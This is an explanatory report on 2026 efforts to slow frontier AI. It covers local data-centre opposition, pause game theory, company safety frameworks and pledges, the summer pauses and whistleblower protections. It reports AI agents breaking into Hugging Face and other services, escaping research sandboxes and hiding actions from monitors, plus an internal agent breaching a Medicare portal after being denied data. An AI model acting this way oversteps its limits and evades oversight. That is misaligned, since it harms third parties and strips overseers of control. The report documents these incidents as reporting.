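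Data Center Watch, a project run by the research firm 10a Labs, counted 396 active groups opposed to data centres at the end of 2025. By the end of March 2026 it counted 833, in 49 American states, according to Fortune (2026).

According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Data Center Watch counted at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, in all of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported in May. The pace slowed in the second quarter of 2026, for which TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion.

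These totals are easy to misread because Data Center Watch's free summary doesn't define "blocked", "delayed" or "value". 10a Labs sells the project-level data that would show how the terms are used. "Blocked" usually means that officials refused permission or the developer gave up, "delayed" means that the project may still go ahead, and "value" means the investment the developer announced. If Data Center Watch uses the words this way, delaying a $10 billion project by three months adds as much to the total as cancelling it. A project that stays delayed might also appear in more than one quarter, so adding the quarters could count it twice.

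Most of the affected projects were probably delayed rather than cancelled. Fortune reports six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. If the last figure covers the same 75 projects that Data Center Watch counted, about 50 of them had not been cancelled. A few giant projects also dominate the dollar figures. Data Center Watch (2025) valued the projects affected in the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, well over half of that year's total.

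Election results are easier to verify. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many press reports use figures from the following morning, when Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, with 33 restrictive ones passed, six more ahead and five places yet to report. Ballotpedia, an elections reference site, found at least 50 measures across the whole of 2026. Of the 47 that had been decided, 46 had gone in favour of limits, as Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*. The one exception in each count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected an extra review of large industrial projects.

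In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes on these measures, 77% of them for restrictions. The places voting were small, with an average of only about 6,000 votes per measure. About half of the measures were in Ohio.

The new rules vary widely. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, banned data centres outright. Many other places capped a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some limits last only 180 days. One measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State law often protects projects that officials have already approved.

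### How much of this slows frontier AI?

Blocking a data centre slows a frontier developer only if the developer can't get the same computing power elsewhere in time. A cancelled project may reappear in another county, and a vote against a project doesn't always stop it. Fortune describes one site where construction began weeks after residents voted no.

Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That equals about 6% of the 38 gigawatts developers expect to bring into operation by 2027. The report seems to contradict Data Center Watch's count of 75 projects in one quarter, probably because formal bans are a small part of the opposition. Residents can also delay projects at permit hearings or in court, and a town can ban data centres even when nobody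 plans to build one there.

Data centres are also delayed for reasons other than opposition. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate that perhaps half of the data centres due to start operating in 2026 will be late. Trouble getting electricity is a big reason, and a developer waiting two years for a grid connection may face angry residents at the same time.

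The most important official pause is in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the power grid while the state audits its energy supply. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, has promised an immediate moratorium on new approvals and construction. Texas has more than 400 data centres, so a long halt there would matter far more than a ban in a small town. But Abbott acted because the grid was strained, and his pause could end once the grid has more capacity.

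The 25-megawatt caps protect local grids reasonably well but barely restrict AI training, so they are poorly suited to the global danger. If each of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a site just under the cap could run nearly 18,000 of them. On the assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, those chips would pass the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 16 hours and reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about nine weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest sites face delays.

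Limits on new sites could even help the companies that built early. National Law Review points out that existing data centres will face less competition and may charge higher rents. A developer short of chips can also prioritise training runs and ration customers' use. Rationing would reduce its revenue, which might indirectly slow later models.

Local campaigns have therefore slowed some construction and probably made it more expensive. None of the counts shows that the campaigns delayed the training of a frontier model.

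### Should safety campaigners join forces with everyone else?

People who oppose data centres mostly do so for reasons other than fear of advanced AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that voters he met almost always raised utility bills and data centres. The article traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. In Ohio, a university poll found that 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities. The director of the institute that ran the poll told FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that people worried about electricity bills and the grid.

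Some campaigners see these voters as allies that the AI safety movement lacks. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction from AI, wants to reach people through their worries about children, jobs and data centres. In a 2025 poll cited in the article, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, which supports the campaigners' view.

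Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues against a popular movement. He thinks safety campaigners' main assets are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could waste both. The demands that draw crowds, such as data-centre moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy, and lawmakers could meet them while leaving extinction risk out of the bill. McCoy replies that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and political influence, so safety campaigners need allies with power of their own. Transformer adds that a few well-connected experts have already tried privately to get AI regulated, without success. Leicht admits that insiders are bad at explaining the danger to everyone else and says he has no solution.

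The London march of February 2026 offers some evidence for both of them. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants binding citizens' assemblies on AI, and it drew several times as many people as PauseAI had the summer before. One of Pull the Plug's founders said in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that campaigners need not choose between present harms and future ones. But one speaker talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, an invitation to a march on 5 December, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment but doesn't mention extinction or a pause.

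McCoy's case became stronger in November. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium on data centres. Many of them would probably have won anyway in such a good year for Democrats, but they now have a promise to keep. No campaign about superintelligence alone has won the support of nearly as many.

The alliance could still break up easily, because the industry can meet many of the local complaints without slowing down. Trump has asked companies to promise to pay for their own electricity, and the National Law Review suggests that developers fund their own infrastructure or generate power on site. Households may lose interest once their bills stop rising, even though more capable models would be just as dangerous.

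Safety campaigners would therefore gain most from demands that also serve residents. A 25-megawatt cap gives safety campaigners almost nothing. The national moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez fits better, because residents would get the halt they want and safety campaigners would have a say in the conditions for lifting it.

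## Can professional norms and company commitments slow AI?

AI researchers and companies can also choose to slow down without waiting for voters or legislators. Biologists have done this with dangerous experiments. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for days or weeks at a time, but there is little sign that this slowed AI development as a whole.

### How a norm works without a law

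A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group will and won't do. It can restrain even a scientist who disagrees with it, because journals can reject his papers, funders can deny him grants, and colleagues can refuse to work with him. Usually they don't have to, because people who expect to lose their reputation for breaking a norm don't try to break it.

These penalties work better on universities than on AI companies. A frontier developer gets its money from investors and customers, and it doesn't have to publish its methods. But it needs skilled staff, who can choose between employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices, and he calls this a "race to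 the top".

Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to seem like a good fit for the company.

### Two precedents from biology

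In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

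About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

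As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium. It covered only a few kinds of experiment, and within two years most of that work could resume under the new rules. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of the American ones depended on the NIH for money. The technique also offered little profit yet. By 1977 several teams were competing to clone the gene for insulin, and one at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The norm also did not restrain governments that worked in secret. The Soviet germ-weapons programme used genetic engineering for years after Asilomar.

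The norm against heritable genome editing was less effective at first. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the change can pass to later generations. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to try this in patients before it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV.

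A small team could do this in secret with tools many laboratories owned. Chinese investigators found that He had raised the money himself and forged the ethical approval. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans and some urged him to stop, but none of them went public, partly because it wasn't clear whom to tell. The norm was also rather vague. In a 2017 report, the US National Academies had accepted that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, and He took this as support.

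The norm worked better once people knew about the breach. Scientists condemned He almost unanimously, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made the practice a crime. A third edited child from the same project was born in 2019, and nobody has confirmed another since. In 2025, several American companies began raising money for embryo-editing research, so the norm may soon face commercial pressure, which has mostly been absent so far.

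A frontier training run is much harder to hide from colleagues than an edited embryo, because it takes a huge data centre and many people. But the rewards for going ahead are far larger than Berg or He could expect, and no agency like the NIH can cut off an AI company's funding.

### Why companies race when both would rather pause

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause for six months. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits, reputation and own exposure to a disaster.

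| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 9 |
| **A continues** | A gets 9, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does better by continuing, whether or not B pauses. If B pauses, A gets 9 instead of 6, and if B continues, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both paused.

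Now suppose A promises to pause for exactly as long as B does, and can see what B is doing. B can no longer get 9, because A will resume as soon as it sees B continuing. B gets 6 if it pauses and 2 if it continues, so it should pause.

If A can't see what B is doing, B can claim to have paused and train in secret. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors catch this early enough for A to respond. B's expected payoff is then 9(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 9 − 7*q* from cheating and 6 from an honest pause. B does better by cheating only if *q* is below 3/7, or about 43%, so the inspectors don't have to be perfect. But inspection doesn't deter B if A would stay paused regardless, because B would still get 9 after being caught. The companies therefore need both the inspectors and the conditional promise, unless a government punishes the cheat instead.

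A third company can ruin the arrangement by continuing while A and B pause. The pause might then be worth only 1 to each of them, which is less than they get from racing.

### Open letters and what developers did next

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

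None of the leading developers announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, in July, less than four months after signing. The letter's signatories had described a joint, verified pause, which is the right kind according to the payoff table, but they had no inspectors and no developer willing to make the first conditional promise.

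Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a six-month pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could hardly deceive anyone or act in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about dangerous AI. He has a point about technical research, but governments and companies could have used those six months to set up inspections, which would have been very useful in 2026.

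The Future of Life Institute made a different request in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how, which probably made it easier for people with such different politics to agree.

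### Safety frameworks and Anthropic's broken promise

A safety framework is a published policy in which a company specifies the model capabilities that trigger particular safeguards or a halt. In principle, such a policy could make a pause almost automatic. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

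Each company chooses its own limits and can change them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on how the company updates it. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. A company may also write one framework for the authorities and another for itself, as thezvi accuses Anthropic of doing with the framework it published under California's SB 53.

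Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence over research and policy. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

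Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people. A more basic objection is that the pledge mattered only because there was a race. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop is worth little if the company withdraws it when keeping it would hurt its business.

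Anthropic's argument is still reasonable given the payoff table, where a company that pauses alone gets nothing. But the same reasoning supports a promise to stop if named rivals did and outsiders could check. Anthropic later said it would slow down if every rival did too, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is close to the promise the Stop the AI Race marchers want, and just as easy to make.

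### The pauses of summer 2026

In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter can put more pressure on developers than the 2023 letter did, because the signatories do the work they want to slow and could refuse to continue. But the first pauses came only after something had gone wrong.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

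OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in this training for the latest models the company intended to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work.

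Some of the new safeguards may slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. The company now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models undergo reinforcement learning or evaluations with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, this would cut the amount of such work by about a sixth. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also begun to rewrite its main safety framework.

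Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during security tests. The company said on 31 August that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI had to pause again on 20 September, this time stopping the training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training.

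Outsiders had only a partial view of these repairs. On 22 October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

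OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. By early December, about two months later, the company had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

### Amodei's plan and the pledges that followed

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published the first of his essays in favour of slower development. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that in 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

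Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step would provide verification, and the second could provide the conditional promise. He warned that some forms of coordination would need government help for legal reasons. American competition law is one obstacle, since rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel.

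Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't stop the company from using that model to build a better one. Withholding models also gives society less practice with new systems, as Shah feared a slowdown might.

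Agreement on the second step has been slower. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman discussed three industry proposals with his staff in October, and stresses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to accept one. UA.News reports that at the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. OpenAI has also suggested that companies track how well their models predict text after pretraining. A shared measure like this would help, because nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of AI development without a way to measure that pace.

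On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and let an independent committee of the board review the results. The accord does not limit training. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that there is no formal way to enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

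The administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It met the companies again on 3 December and set target dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of December, and minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. Board committees "will aim to" meet by then too. These dates at least make it easy to see whether a company has kept its promises.

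### Anthropic's second attempt

Amodei's November essay went further than his first. Besides the delay of at least six weeks before pretraining its next model, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. The delay helped the company move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei said the delay, unlike the summer pauses, did not follow an accident.

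The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

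Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability. On that assumption, Anthropic's rule would add at most 84 days of delay, and Amodei's proposed law would add between 360 and 540 days. The latter is roughly the lower half of the year or two that Amodei said in September could make a large difference. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited for permission to use the new one.

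Techtrenches.dev objects that outsiders never saw the original November date for pretraining and will not see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. But the company had already told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it was delaying a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, even techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic delayed something.

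Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei said yes, his disagreement with the protesters would mostly be about whether China and other rivals would stop, and a good treaty could resolve it.

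### Who can check the companies?

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company laptops and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove information such as customer data and some details of how its models work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has let in evaluators too, but thezvi complains that neither company has given evaluators everything employee-like access would imply.

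An earlier METR study shows how much such details matter. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks under a separate arrangement that let the company remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this material could have helped other developers move faster. That is a fair reason for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but without the material, readers have to trust METR.

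Evaluators also can't hold a company to a promise it hasn't made. They can report that Anthropic started pretraining early, but neither Anthropic's pace nor OpenAI's depends on what evaluators find at the other company. The table shows what the two companies stopped and what outsiders could know about it.

| 2026 | What stopped | For how long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
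| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| August | Anthropic's external cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Mostly Anthropic's own account |
| 20 September–1 October | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | METR and Redwood found weaknesses but had not verified the repairs |
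| October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, but a successor soon followed | Anyone could see that OpenAI had not released it |
| November–January 2027 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | METR's staff inside the company may be able to check |

### Did AI development slow down?

The best evidence suggests that development had been speeding up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that, by METR's account, Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of this. The figures mostly cover the months before the pauses,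 so they can't show whether development would have been even faster without the pauses.

Companies continued to release new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days in total, and smaller runs continued during the first. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had come at great cost and delayed frontier research, so the pauses did set it back somewhat. But a delay of a few weeks at one company is small compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped for, especially if its rivals continue.

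A narrower halt may be easier to agree on. In early December the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026). Any further work would stay within a small team in close contact with the agency. Like the 1974 moratorium, this pause would cover only one kind of research at a few laboratories. But the request came from a government agency, which companies have more reason to heed than an open letter.

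## What can whistleblowers do, and what protects them?

Most of what the public knows about the pauses of 2026 comes from the companies that paused. Whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to a manager, a regulator or the public, can reveal what a company leaves out. They have made OpenAI change its contracts, but none is known to have stopped a training run.

### The steps open to an insider

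An employee who thinks a model is dangerous will usually tell a manager first. The manager may be able to fix the problem within days, and no confidential information leaves the company. If the manager doesn't fix it, the employee can go to the board, to officials or to the public.

| Step | What it can trigger | What the person risks |
|---|---|---|
| Report to a manager or safety team | A repair, more tests or a later release | A bad review, removal from the project, dismissal |
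| Report to the board | An internal investigation or a change of executives | The same, and a breach with senior management |
| Report to a regulator | Demands for documents, fines, or an order to stop where the law allows one | Dismissal, and a lawsuit if no law protects the report |
| Report to legislators | Hearings, subpoenas, a new law | The same, plus publicity for anyone who testifies |
| Going to the press | Public pressure and official investigations | Dismissal, a lawsuit for breach of confidence, occasionally prosecution |
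| Resignation with a public statement | Press attention and pressure from former colleagues | Salary, unvested shares, some future jobs, and all access to later evidence |

A board that dismisses its chief executive may not be able to make the decision last. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of lying to his executives. The board dismissed Altman that November, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

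Going to the board can also be risky for someone more junior. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, sent the directors a memo in 2023 about weak protection against foreign spies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI says that his security concerns did not lead to the firing and that he had leaked information.

Whom a whistleblower tells first can determine whether the law protects them. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities fraud, covers only those who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Someone who told only a manager has to rely on other laws. American law rarely protects a private-sector employee who goes straight to the press.

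### Why AI is a hard case

Much of the conduct that worries AI researchers breaks no law. An engineer who discovers that a car company has faked its emissions tests can cite a legal limit, but no American law sets a standard for how reliably a company must be able to control a model before training a stronger one.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If an OpenAI employee had noticed beforehand that the model might escape its test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Protections for private employees mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state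 laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception.

The same gap affects evidence. Test results and training logs are usually trade secrets. A 2016 federal law lets people show trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected legal violation. An employee who hands over the results of a frightening but legal experiment may not be protected.

Few outsiders could judge the results anyway. A journalist who receives a chart of a model's behaviour in a simulated attack can't easily tell whether it is alarming or routine, and many of the people who could tell work for the companies or own their shares. The warning is also usually a prediction. Two honest researchers can look at the same test and disagree about what the next model will do, so an employer can describe nearly any warning as one side of a scientific dispute.

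### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He later said this was at least 85% of his family's wealth.

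The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise of silence. Kokotajlo got this result without revealing anything about OpenAI's models, which made it hard for the company to accuse him of endangering anyone. But OpenAI could also give way easily, since the change didn't affect what it trained.

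In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The last request was the boldest because it would have let an employee decide when the channels had failed. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year, but no major developer has accepted all four requests.

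In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything confidential. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede such reports, so in this case the complainants could name a rule they thought OpenAI had broken. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI produce all its agreements and to fine it for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. No public penalty seems to have followed.

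Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had received the complaint, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, cites the chilling effect of nondisclosure and severance agreements as a reason for the bill and reports that 22 groups had written to the responsible committee in support.

### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

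OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, a few weeks after she objected to a risky product and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't prove it wasn't, either, and other employees who are considering a complaint have to guess whether it was.

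The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic early in 2026 to study poetry and warned that the world was in peril. Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September got far more attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and suggested pacing agreements between laboratories or a temporary ban on some advances in capability. One version of the posts' reach is that they were viewed 100 million times, while Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw them.

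Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview relayed by Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, that he still thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere but had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He feared that events might be out of control by the end of 2027.

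The reply from inside Anthropic was perhaps more informative than the resignation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, answered that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. An employer can less easily dismiss a departing researcher as a pessimist when a senior colleague who is staying agrees with him.

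Coxon gave the public an expert's opinion rather than evidence of a particular danger. He said that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private, a claim outsiders cannot verify. Amodei published his first essay in favour of slower development four days later, but he gave other reasons, so Coxon's resignation may have had little to do with the essay.

### How long can an incident stay hidden?

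OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how long outsiders may not know about an incident. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read non-public data there. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

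Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, which come from emails and messages tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
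| 11 September | Australian staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

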